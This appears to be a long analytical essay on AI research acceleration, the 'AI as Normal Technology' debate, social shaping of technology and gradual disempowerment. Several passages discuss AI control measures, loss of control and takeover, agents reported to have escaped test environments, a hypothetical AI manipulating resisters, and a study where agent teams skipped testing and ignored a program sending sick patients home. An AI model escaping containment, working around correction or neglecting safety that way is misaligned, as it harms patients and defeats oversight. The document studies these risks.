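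Outsiders can't examine the rest of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic also withheld much of the analysis of possible bottlenecks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could reasonably conclude that progress had jumped once and then continued at the old rate. The acceleration becomes clear only with models that Anthropic had not released.

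### How much work AI must be doing

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two if progress there has doubled. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

AI models improve because their makers train them with more computing power and find better software methods. Suppose each contributes half of the improvement. If computing power keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of improvement. If software contributes two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

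Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that they are about equally important:

$$\text{pace of software progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{computing for experiments}}$$

If the computing available for experiments stays the same, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more labour every month. Cotra roughly guesses that the figure is now ten. Anthropic's staff have informally estimated their own gain at about twelve, but the 2025 trial is a good reason not to treat that estimate as confirmation.

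The result depends heavily on the first number. If Anthropic's progress is 1.4 times as fast and AI is the only cause, the same method gives a labour gain of only about 2.6 to 3.2, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If progress is 1.1 times as fast, the gain is 1.3 to 1.4. Anthropic's code output is consistent with a gain above the bottom of this range. Its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, calculates that this implies at least a twofold gain in researchers' output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some colleagues at METR disagree.

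Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Even if AI is useful now, that will happen only if the returns to software research stay high enough to sustain the acceleration and a shortage of computing for experiments doesn't hold it back.

### The work that remains with people

The evidence supports the first part of the premise behind a fast takeoff. AI now does a large amount of AI research work, and it has probably sped up progress at Anthropic. The evidence for a self-sustaining acceleration is much weaker. DeepMind used AI for most of its production code without a measurable speed-up, which shows that writing code was not the only thing limiting its progress.

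People still choose the research questions and decide which results to believe. At OpenAI, they also decide which results to pursue and whether to scale up, pause or release a system. These decisions take much less time than programming, but they determine whether the programming was worth doing. If agents produce ten times as many experiments, a laboratory's progress may depend mostly on how well its managers choose among them.

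AI's weakness in judgement may not last. The models that failed Epoch AI's test are several months old, and results on METR's tasks show how much can change in that time. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. Repeating the ratings would give earlier warning than a single score, because it would show which tasks still needed people.

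Such ratings also need to distinguish what AI cannot do from what a company does not let it do. DeepMind's engineers may steer 88 per cent of code changes because the AI would otherwise get them wrong, or partly because the company wants someone to be responsible for its products. A better model would reduce the need for people in the first case, but in the second they would stay involved until managers changed the rules. A laboratory could find out which explanation is right by recording how often its reviewers find something that needs correcting.

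## How users and organisations affect the spread of AI

A laboratory could automate all its research and still change little elsewhere until people used the results. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) base their case against a fast takeoff on this delay between invention and use. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades while remaining under human control. They also reject technological determinism, and their essay is one of the best-known attempts to apply something like the social shaping of technology to advanced AI.

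### Four stages with different speeds

Kapoor and Narayanan separate four stages that people often treat as one thing called AI progress.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Researchers make AI more capable | A new language model | The cost of computing, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Applications | Companies turn methods into products | A code editor with AI built in | Learning from real use, where mistakes are costly |
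| Adoption | A person or firm decides to use a product | A programmer tries the editor | Habits, and the time it takes to learn a product's weaknesses |
| Diffusion | Use spreads and organisations change to suit it | Software firms change how they check code | Regulation, and changes that many people must agree on |

The evidence for slow diffusion is strongest where mistakes are dangerous. In earlier work, Kapoor and Narayanan listed about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics,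 so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

Danger also limits how fast a product can learn. The program AlphaZero learned in a few hours to play chess better than any person, by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software could handle more realistic roads and so collect better data. That took more than two decades, because engineers could not let the cars crash millions of times. Companies also hold a lot of tacit knowledge, so AI may have to learn much the same job separately in each one.

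Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AI will soon improve itself without limit, but they say their argument does not depend on that doubt. They think benefits and risks come mainly from using AI, so people would have time to adapt even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

Kapoor and Narayanan call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction" in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. This makes the view hard to test, for much the same reason Drago gave when criticising Mechanize. If AI transformed the world within two years, they could say that people had failed to treat it as a normal technology. However, they have made some specific predictions, including that AI will not forecast elections much better than trained people.

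### Control with ordinary tools

Many takeoff theorists want to make sure a very powerful AI has the right goals. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather keep AI from acquiring so much power, and think familiar engineering methods can do this. Companies can audit a system before release, monitor it in use, and give it access only to what it needs for a task. They can also install circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a set limit. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI what to do and checking the results, mainly because badly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth buying.

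Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo has been cautious and leads the market. Uber, which was notoriously lax about safety, had to sell its self-driving unit, and the more aggressive Cruise fell behind after regulators took away its licence. The example supports their view that markets and light regulation can reward safety, but it covers only a few companies in an industry where a crash is easy to blame on the manufacturer. They acknowledge that social media went differently, because its harms are much harder to trace to a product.

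They leave military AI out of their analysis, although the competition Dafoe describes would probably be strongest there. They also assume that AI will not be much more capable than people assisted by AI. If that assumption is wrong, auditors may not understand what they are auditing.

### Electric motors in old factories

The historical model for slow gains comes from the economist Paul David's study of American factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electricity made little difference to the productivity statistics for nearly 40 years.

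In a steam-powered factory, a large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to each machine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. This brought only modest savings, because the machines still had to stand wherever the shafts could reach them. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. They also had to train workers differently and give them more freedom. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, estimates that the whole reorganisation took nearly half a century.

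Part of the delay in adopting electricity had causes that may not apply to AI. An owner with a working steam engine had little reason to scrap it, and electricity was expensive at first. AI doesn't require a new building, and its price has fallen quickly. OpenAI charged a quarter as much for GPT-4o as for the older GPT-4, though GPT-4o was at least as good. David's study is therefore good evidence that firms have to reorganise before they gain much from a new technology, but a poor guide to how long this will take with AI.

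### AI as a social technology

The political scientist Henry Farrell gives a more political explanation for slow change. In *Understanding AI as a social technology* (Programmable Mutter), he writes that a major technology requires economic and social changes, and that people fight over which changes to make and who should benefit.

Farrell compares AI to markets and bureaucracies, which he also calls social technologies. Each condenses far more information than any person could handle. A price reflects what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and an official form reduces a complicated life to a few categories. A language model similarly condenses written culture. On this view, AI's most important effects may be on how people share knowledge and govern themselves, and measuring the hours it saves would not capture them.

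This is why Farrell thinks "normal" is the wrong word. He quotes the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, who worries that the word implies AI will behave in ways we already understand from other technologies. Kapoor and Narayanan had said in their guide that normal does not mean predictable, and that chatbots had already harmed some users' mental health in ways that surprised most observers. Farrell still thinks they have little to say about which effects to expect.

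His comparison also weakens the case that slow change is easier to control. Markets and bureaucracies developed over generations, yet the people whose lives they disrupt can seldom redirect them. Slow adoption gives people time to respond to AI, but they also need institutions that can act in that time.

Farrell is as sceptical of a takeoff as Kapoor and Narayanan are. In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025), he doubts that current approaches will lead to self-improving AGI any time soon. He wrote this more than a year before METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up.

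### How much people use AI

More than a billion people now use AI, but many use it only a little. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Firms have been slower to adopt it. In August 2025 about 10 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services, up from about 4 per cent two years earlier. The share has probably risen since. Software developers use AI far more than most other workers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which more than 70 per cent of developers said they used AI every day.

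In their guide, Kapoor and Narayanan dismiss a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. They attribute this rapid growth to curious early adopters and point out that ChatGPT took another year to reach 200 million. But growth then picked up, and by the time they published the guide, OpenAI was reporting about 700 million weekly users.

They have a better example in OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after the first release, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to a thinking model automatically, so people no longer had to change their habits. An AI company can therefore quickly remove limits on adoption that depend on its product's design, but limits that depend on laws or on how a hospital is organised are harder for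 it to remove.

### A company that ordered its engineers to double their output

He and colleagues studied a software company where conditions for adoption were close to ideal. It paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use, and in June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use them to double productivity within a year. The company measured productivity in merged pull requests, which are code changes that colleagues have accepted.

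The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers had started using AI at different times, the researchers could compare the change in each one's output with that of colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over the same months.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers went from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The order itself had little direct effect. Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they began using AI and kept rising as they used it more. After allowing for changes that affected everyone, He and colleagues estimate that AI had raised a developer's output by about 46 per cent by the end. The size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods gave average gains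 of only 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

As in David's factories, old arrangements held back the gains. Developers' output rose by 44 per cent in collections of code the company had created since 2022. The rise in older collections was 12 per cent, too small to distinguish from chance. The newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason for the difference.

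The extra code overloaded reviewers, who each had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the company came to rely more on automated review. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that drew a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Kapoor and Narayanan had warned that when people must approve everything AI does, they tend to start approving it without real scrutiny. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise, which is reassuring, but this measure would miss many kinds of defect.

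Ten months is very fast compared with electrification, but a fast takeoff might last only about that long. The company was also unusually willing to adopt AI, and it was in the industry where AI is most useful.

### From code to customers, and refusal in schools

More code does not necessarily lead to more software that people use. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. Kapoor and Narayanan would expect this, since somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade customers to try it. Some of the extra code may lead to releases later, or improve products in ways that the number of releases doesn't measure.

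Public institutions can also refuse AI. In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). Elected and appointed officials can evidently still decide how their own institutions use AI, even after it has become popular. They have less influence over what children do at home, and almost none over how fast AI improves, because laboratories don't need schoolchildren to use their current models in order to develop new ones.

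### Laboratories that use their own models

The main weakness in the argument from slow adoption is that a laboratory can use a new model for research straight away, while hospitals and schools are still deciding whether to buy it.

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare generative AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity as it spread, but growth returned to normal once everybody had one. The dynamo and the microscope had longer-lasting effects, the dynamo because it led to many further inventions and the microscope because it made research itself more productive. Baily and colleagues think generative AI has features of both. Kapoor and Narayanan reason mostly from the dynamo, which had to reach factories everywhere, whereas a microscope only has to reach scientists.

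OpenAI and Anthropic have already used AI heavily in their own research, ahead of the rest of the economy, and Anthropic's progress sped up most clearly in models it had not released. But DeepMind's experience shows that heavy use does not guarantee faster research.

Laboratories still depend on the outside world for money, chips, electricity and information about what works. The evidence that these dependencies would slow them down is stronger for some than for others.

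Lack of revenue has done little to limit AI laboratories while investors have been willing to pay for their expansion. Even if investors stopped paying, a laboratory might earn a great deal from a few industries long before AI spread through the economy. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending per developer on Anthropic's coding tool rose from $42 to $856 in nine months.

Chips and electricity are firmer limits, because no laboratory can train a model without them. Local opponents have blocked some American data centres, and voters sided with them in most of the local ballots of November 2026. But cancelling a data centre only limits how many chips a laboratory adds. The laboratory can still do research with the chips it has, and little is known about how far that research could go, as Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates show.

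How much AI developers need feedback from users depends on the kind of work they want AI to do. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AlphaZero with Waymo and argues that progress in a normal technology depends on lessons that people can learn only by using it. AI research partly resembles both. AI can learn from quick, scored experiments almost as it learns chess, but judging whether a research idea is important can take much longer. A laboratory's own staff can supply much of this feedback, so outside users are not essential to AI research. The laboratory would need them much more to improve its AI at medicine, where it has to learn from patients.

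So slow adoption is a reason to expect AI to transform the economy gradually, but it provides little assurance that AI itself will improve gradually. It also helps people control AI less than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. They write that the long path from a new capability to its effects gives individuals, institutions and policymakers many chances to intervene. But when a laboratory uses a model only for its own research, most of those people are not involved, and the laboratory's managers make most of the decisions.

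### Debate with the forecasters

Two weeks before Kapoor and Narayanan published their essay in April 2025, a group of forecasters released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman within a few years. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote it, replied to the essay in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of its claims, including those about slow diffusion and speed limits on progress. Alexander was surprised that Kapoor and Narayanan hardly mentioned self-improvement, which he considered central. They answered in their guide that AI cannot remove the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI by improving its own design, because those obstacles lie outside the AI.

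Kapoor and Narayanan had initially dismissed the feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but in the guide they say they now think it has a real cause. People used to get access to a new technology gradually, as prices fell, whereas a new AI feature reaches everybody at once and they have to decide immediately whether to use it. They also accept in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

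In November 2025 the two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, and that AI this capable would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They are therefore much closer on policy than one would expect from their forecasts. They still disagree about how soon such AI could arrive and how quickly it would change the world.

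Kapoor and Narayanan have since started testing AI on long, messy real-world tasks. In April 2026 they and 15 colleagues reported that an agent had built a simple iPhone app and got it through Apple's review process. The agent made two errors: it lost track of its login details and invented a telephone number for Apple's reviewers. One of these errors needed human help. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which only $25 was spent on building and submitting the app. Agents did much worse in the July test on unpublished research questions, which Peter Kirgis, another member of the project, ran with colleagues. The results suggest that AI is overcoming some practical obstacles faster than the obstacles to original research.

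The pair make their most important qualification in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), where they accept that attackers can misuse AI to cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. They still oppose strict limits on which models companies may release, because competitors can match the best models within months. They favour helping hospitals, schools and power companies find and fix their weaknesses, although they admit that the US government has been bad at organising such work.

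The value of a few months' delay depends on the speed of the takeoff. If AI takes decades to change the world, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, a few months make little difference. If the critical period lasts only a year, the same delay could provide much of the time that hospitals and power companies have to prepare.

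## Whether people still steer technology when AI does the work

People such as cyclists, admirals and school officials shaped earlier technologies. Researchers on social shaping seldom had to specify that people made the choices, because nothing else could. AI agents now write much of the code at leading laboratories and run many of the experiments, so AI increasingly shapes the next AI. People could lose influence over the result if they hand over so many decisions that their own wishes stop mattering, or if AI systems pursue aims that conflict with theirs and resist correction.

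### Technology out of control before AI

Langdon Winner studied the first possibility long before anyone had built a capable AI. *Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977) uses its title as a label for every claim that technology has escaped human control. Winner admits that the idea looks "patently bizarre" and asks why so many level-headed people, including the physicist Werner Heisenberg, came to believe it.

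Much of his answer is that people build technical systems too large for anyone to understand or direct. They remain nominally in charge but mostly do what the system requires. He calls one form of this "reverse adaptation". Mars Hill Audio summarises it as people adjusting their ends to suit the technical means they have. A laboratory would be doing this if it dropped an important research question because its AI agents were better at questions with checkable answers.

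Winner also discusses stories in which machines come alive, such as E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops". In it, people live underground and depend on a Machine for everything, until hardly any of them can imagine living without it. Winner thinks the life in such machines is human life that people have transferred to them and then experience as foreign. On this reading, the danger comes from people who have stopped exercising their own will, since the Machine doesn't have one.

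Large systems also make it hard to hold anyone responsible. Winner describes a presidential panel that examined the Pentagon in the late 1960s and often could not find out who had made important decisions. People close to a harmful act can say they followed orders, and their superiors can say they didn't know. Winner expected the same problem in AI. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky had argued that programmers may not fully understand what their programs will do, and so deserve neither full credit nor full responsibility for the results. Winner asked what would then stop such a program from becoming deadly, and answered that it would certainly not be the programmer.

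Winner's favourite illustration is Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein*. Victor Frankenstein brings his creature to life, then panics and runs away without making any arrangements for it. Winner blames the later deaths largely on this neglect. But the example goes beyond his theory because the creature, unlike Forster's Machine, has aims of its own, bargains with its maker, and takes revenge when the bargain fails.

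### Scallops as participants

Actor-network theory, an approach within STS, counts non-human things as participants in events. Its followers describe a technology as the product of a network of people and things, any of which can help or hinder the others.

*Some elements of a sociology of translation* (Callon, 1986), one of the founding studies of actor-network theory, follows three marine biologists who wanted to restore the scallops of St Brieuc Bay in Brittany. In Japan they had seen scallop larvae attach to collectors hung in the sea, where starfish and dredges could not reach them. To repeat this in France, they needed local fishermen, other scientists and the scallops to cooperate. About a hundred larvae attached in the first trial, enough to persuade the other scientists. In the following years the collectors stayed empty. Then, one Christmas Eve, fishermen raided the protected area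 where scallops from the first trial were growing.

Callon describes both setbacks as participants rejecting the roles that the biologists had given them. He insists on a single vocabulary for nature and society because he thinks sociologists had treated facts about nature as uncertain while taking their own facts about society for granted. Using the same vocabulary doesn't commit him to the view that scallops have opinions. The editors who introduce Latour's *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, another well-known work in the tradition, explain that the tradition's followers believe the behaviour of machines often plays a part in events comparable to that of human behaviour, but not that machines think or decide as people do.

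The method is useful for studying AI because a researcher can record how an agent changed a project without first deciding whether the agent has a mind. Callon also shows that the biologists gained influence by speaking for scallops and fishermen who were not present. A research manager gives an AI a similar position by reading only its summary of what a thousand other agents found.

But a single vocabulary hides the difference that matters most for control. The biologists blamed currents, water temperature and predators for the empty collectors. When they moved a collector, the larvae did not study the new arrangement and look for a way round it. An AI that pursues a goal may search for another route if somebody blocks the first, and it may treat that person as one more obstacle. It needn't be conscious to do this. Developers have disclosed that some of their agents got out of test environments,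 and European officials are now looking into these incidents. An actor-network theorist could say that both an agent and a larva had escaped, but an engineer would also need to know that the agent might find a way through a better net that would be enough to hold the larva.

### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control without any AI resisting them. They observe that economies and governments serve people's interests fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because institutions cannot function without people. If AI replaces people, institutions will no longer need them, and their votes and purchases will have less influence.

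Governments are the clearest case. A state needs its citizens' labour and taxes, and it needs soldiers and police, who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues argue that rulers paid for schools and extended political rights partly because of these needs. They compare a future automated state to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and so has less reason to listen to its taxpayers. AI could also help such a state predict protests and stop them before they grow.

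The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but there are exceptions. Norway has had enormous oil revenues for decades and is still one of the most democratic countries, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Political rights can evidently outlast some of the conditions that produced them. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army, so its example tests only part of the argument.

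Workers influence what the economy produces by spending their wages, so companies mostly make what people want. Kulveit and colleagues report that pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI did most of the work, people might still grow richer through shares or government payments but lose their influence over what the economy produced. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy.

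Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing the profits from AI to give everyone an income, would move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would rely on the government for their living just as it stopped needing them. Companies that profited from AI could also spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion.

Competition can bring this about without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that does not, and countries face a similar choice. Kulveit and colleagues cite Dafoe's work on competition, and their argument applies his thesis to people's own role. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes gradual loss of control as a process with many participants and no single defining event.

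Such a process would be hard to notice, so Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as AI's share of economic output and the proportion of major corporate decisions it makes. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

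### The missing opposition

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that these gradual scenarios are still largely deterministic, although their authors discuss politics and culture at length. In the scenarios, society slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition, and every feedback loop makes matters worse. Jedlička thinks people would notice what was happening, argue about what it meant, and in some cases fight it.

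Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, found a similar gap in the wider literature. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, and few considered infrastructure, politics, the power of large technology companies or people's capacity to act. They searched for papers in September 2024, before Kulveit and colleagues published their paper, and excluded the blogs and reports where much of this debate takes place.

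Jedlička lists several social mechanisms that could change the course of AI.

| Mechanism | What people might do | Jedlička's example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true | Customers who ruin a sound bank because they think it is failing |
| Mobilisation and countermobilisation | Organise against AI, or in its defence | The Luddites, textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12 |
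| Path dependence and lock-in | Keep early choices because reversing them costs too much | Britain's railway gauge, which Parliament settled in 1846 |
| Divergence between countries | Adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules | Stricter laws in the European Union than in the United States |
| Attachment and reactance | Bond with AI, or rebel against it as a threat to their freedom | Children who bonded with household robots within days |

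Some of these mechanisms would help AI spread. Jedlička expects a bloc of "AI loyalists" to form among people whose jobs depend on the industry, and people who love an AI companion may well campaign on its behalf. Lock-in would make an unpopular system harder to remove. A more sociological scenario is therefore less predictable than one of smooth decline, but not necessarily more hopeful.

Jedlička's main proposal is the idea of a "social singularity". Writers on AI often use "technological singularity" for the point at which AI starts to improve explosively and transforms society. A social singularity is a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect the technological one. The response has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protest does not qualify. The social singularity could also come first, since a widely believed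 forecast of an intelligence explosion might lead people to prevent it.

The idea is a useful correction to forecasts that don't account for how people will react to them. But it is hard to test, because Jedlička doesn't say how large a response must be to count, and he accepts that he has not built a predictive model. He is also a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people would not notice the problem and coordinate to stop it. They reply that AI would also weaken the means of resistance, such as strikes, taxes and the threat of revolt. To answer them, Jedlička needs to show that people would act while those means still worked.

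### Time and leverage

Jedlička's historical cases suggest that anger alone is not enough to steer technology. The British government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the factories kept their machines. Farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots, which began in 1830, had more success. Many farmers were slow to replace the machines, partly because labourers could thresh the grain by hand at little extra cost. American screenwriters won limits on studios' use of AI in 2023 after a 148-day strike. They had leverage because studios could not make new programmes without them. A studio with an AI that wrote equally good scripts could have waited much longer before settling.

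A fast takeoff and gradual disempowerment would threaten people's ability to resist in different ways. If the takeoff were limited to software research, a laboratory could automate its own work while almost everyone else still had a job. The government would still rely on human taxpayers and soldiers, and the laboratory would still need electricity from a grid that people ran. The public would keep most of its leverage over the government but have very little time to use it. Under gradual disempowerment, people might have decades, but their leverage would shrink the whole time. Disempowerment could also follow a fast takeoff, if the resulting AI replaced workers everywhere within a few years.

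In the accelerating example from the growth models, software efficiency takes 180 days to double at first and 52 days by the tenth doubling. A strike as long as the screenwriters' that began at the start would end before efficiency had doubled once. If the strike began with the tenth doubling and the research continued, efficiency would double more than three times before the strike ended, making the software about ten times as efficient.

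Jedlička reasonably replies that resistance can start before the takeoff. Campaigners who expect an intelligence explosion can organise for years beforehand, while laboratories still need large staffs and local permission for data centres. But they need evidence to persuade other people, and much of it is inside the companies. A movement that forms only after the acceleration becomes obvious might be too late.

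Jedlička concedes that his mechanisms may take years or decades to work, that a failed revolt can strengthen the people it was meant to remove, and that AI systems might attempt a takeover whatever the public thought. In a footnote he adds that a sufficiently advanced AI might learn to predict social upheavals, and then steer them or set them off. Resistance would then no longer be an independent check, because the AI could influence the resisters.

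### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

If AI did most of the work, people could still influence technology indirectly by deciding how the AI systems were organised. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by giving the same job to a single agent and to a team made up of a manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same model.

In the first task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They were told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but they could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people to meet the first target. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500, which put the average at $1,445 or more. The agents therefore had to choose between keeping to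 the budget and treating enough patients to save more lives.

Teams tended to choose money. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 but only about 5 with the older Opus 4.1. Better models did not always make worse teams, however. In a second task, recommending popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer who tests one agent, or a team on one task, therefore learns little about how a team will behave on a different task.

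Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program. When they noticed that the program would send sick patients home, they were more likely to ignore the problem, excuse it or leave it to another agent. On the sepsis task, these differences accounted statistically for 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents. The link was much weaker on the news task. The researchers used an AI to identify the behaviour in the agents' transcripts and told it the result of each run beforehand. This could have biased its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

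Some remedies, including a group chat and having agents review each other's code, did not reliably work. In the most effective one, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and made one of the programmers the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. Across the models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 32 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. The safety lead alone added about 26 points and the document alone about 15. In other tasks, where agents wrote consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead had a similar benefit with Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap.

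Each agent kept to its own part of the job and none took charge of the whole, a pattern Winner would have recognised from the Pentagon. Sociologists who study accidents in human organisations may therefore have more to contribute to AI safety than one would expect, and a laboratory could apply this lesson at once.

The experiment is less informative about loss of control. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Anthropic's models, working together towards a shared goal, and the manager appointed a safety lead because the researchers had told it to. A safety lead can correct neglect, but it would be much less useful if the whole team had learned an aim its developers did not want, because a lead running on the same model would probably have learned that aim too.

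### Where the evidence runs out

Social shaping theory can accommodate a gradual loss of control fairly easily. At each step, some person or institution decides to rely more on AI, for reasons that a sociologist can investigate. Researchers could ask who delegated a decision, who objected, and what it would take to return the decision to people. Winner's idea of drift already covers part of this. As The Society Pages explains, people commit themselves to technical systems little by little without realising how hard it will be to withdraw. Gradual disempowerment would be an extreme case, in which people's own choices about a technology leave them unable to shape it.

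This result is uncomfortable for the field, because MacKenzie and Wajcman hoped that people who understood social shaping would use that knowledge to gain more control. It is also a reason for some optimism, because if people lose influence through a long series of decisions, they have many chances to decide otherwise, and the history of restraint suggests that they sometimes will.

Social shaping would reach its limit with an AI system that pursued its own aims, understood attempts to correct it, and worked around them faster than institutions could respond. The approach would still help explain where such a system came from, including what its developers rewarded in training and why they released it before they understood it. But its case studies provide no evidence about whether users, regulators or protesters would keep any influence after that, because none involved a technology that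 made plans against the people who built it.

The biologists in St Brieuc Bay could put their collectors back in the water after a bad year, but people who lost control of an AI might not get another attempt if the AI was working to stop them from regaining it.

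## How belief in a takeoff has driven both the race and calls for restraint

Nobody has yet seen a fast takeoff, but for more than fifteen years some people have acted because they expect one. This expectation led some of them to found AI laboratories and others to fund them. In 2026 it also led the heads of those laboratories to ask governments for limits on the laboratories' work.

### Forecasts that help to come true

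Researchers in the sociology of expectations, a branch of STS, study how forecasts affect the technologies they describe. A confident forecast attracts money and talented people. It also sets a deadline, because people who believe it measure their progress against it. In the early 1990s the Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described how promises become requirements. Engineers tell funders what a technology could do, the funders pay for it, and the engineers must then deliver something close to what they promised.

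Merton named this general pattern the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. It is a belief that starts out false and becomes true because people act on it, as when frightened depositors ruin a sound bank. A belief about a technology can come true this way only if the technology is physically possible.

Donald MacKenzie applied the idea to Moore's law. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for another ten years. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. A chip company that expects its rivals to keep to this schedule has to plan its next chip to match, or it will sell badly. Its suppliers need to have their machines ready by the same date, and software companies write programs for the computers they expect customers to have, so none of these companies can safely slow down alone.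 From the early 1990s the American industry published the schedule as a shared "roadmap", with a list of the technical problems to be solved by each year.

The schedule matters because small differences compound. Over twenty years, doubling every two years gives about a thousandfold increase, but doubling every three years gives only about a hundredfold increase.

But shared belief did not make everything chipmakers expected come true. In the early 2000s Intel expected to sell 10-gigahertz processors within about a decade, but heat stopped them at less than half that speed. Forecasters in the 1970s were just as confident about nuclear power, and the world ended up with less than half of even their lowest forecast. MacKenzie's account explains why companies worked so hard to keep to a trend that was possible, but it doesn't show that any trend will hold if enough people believe in it.

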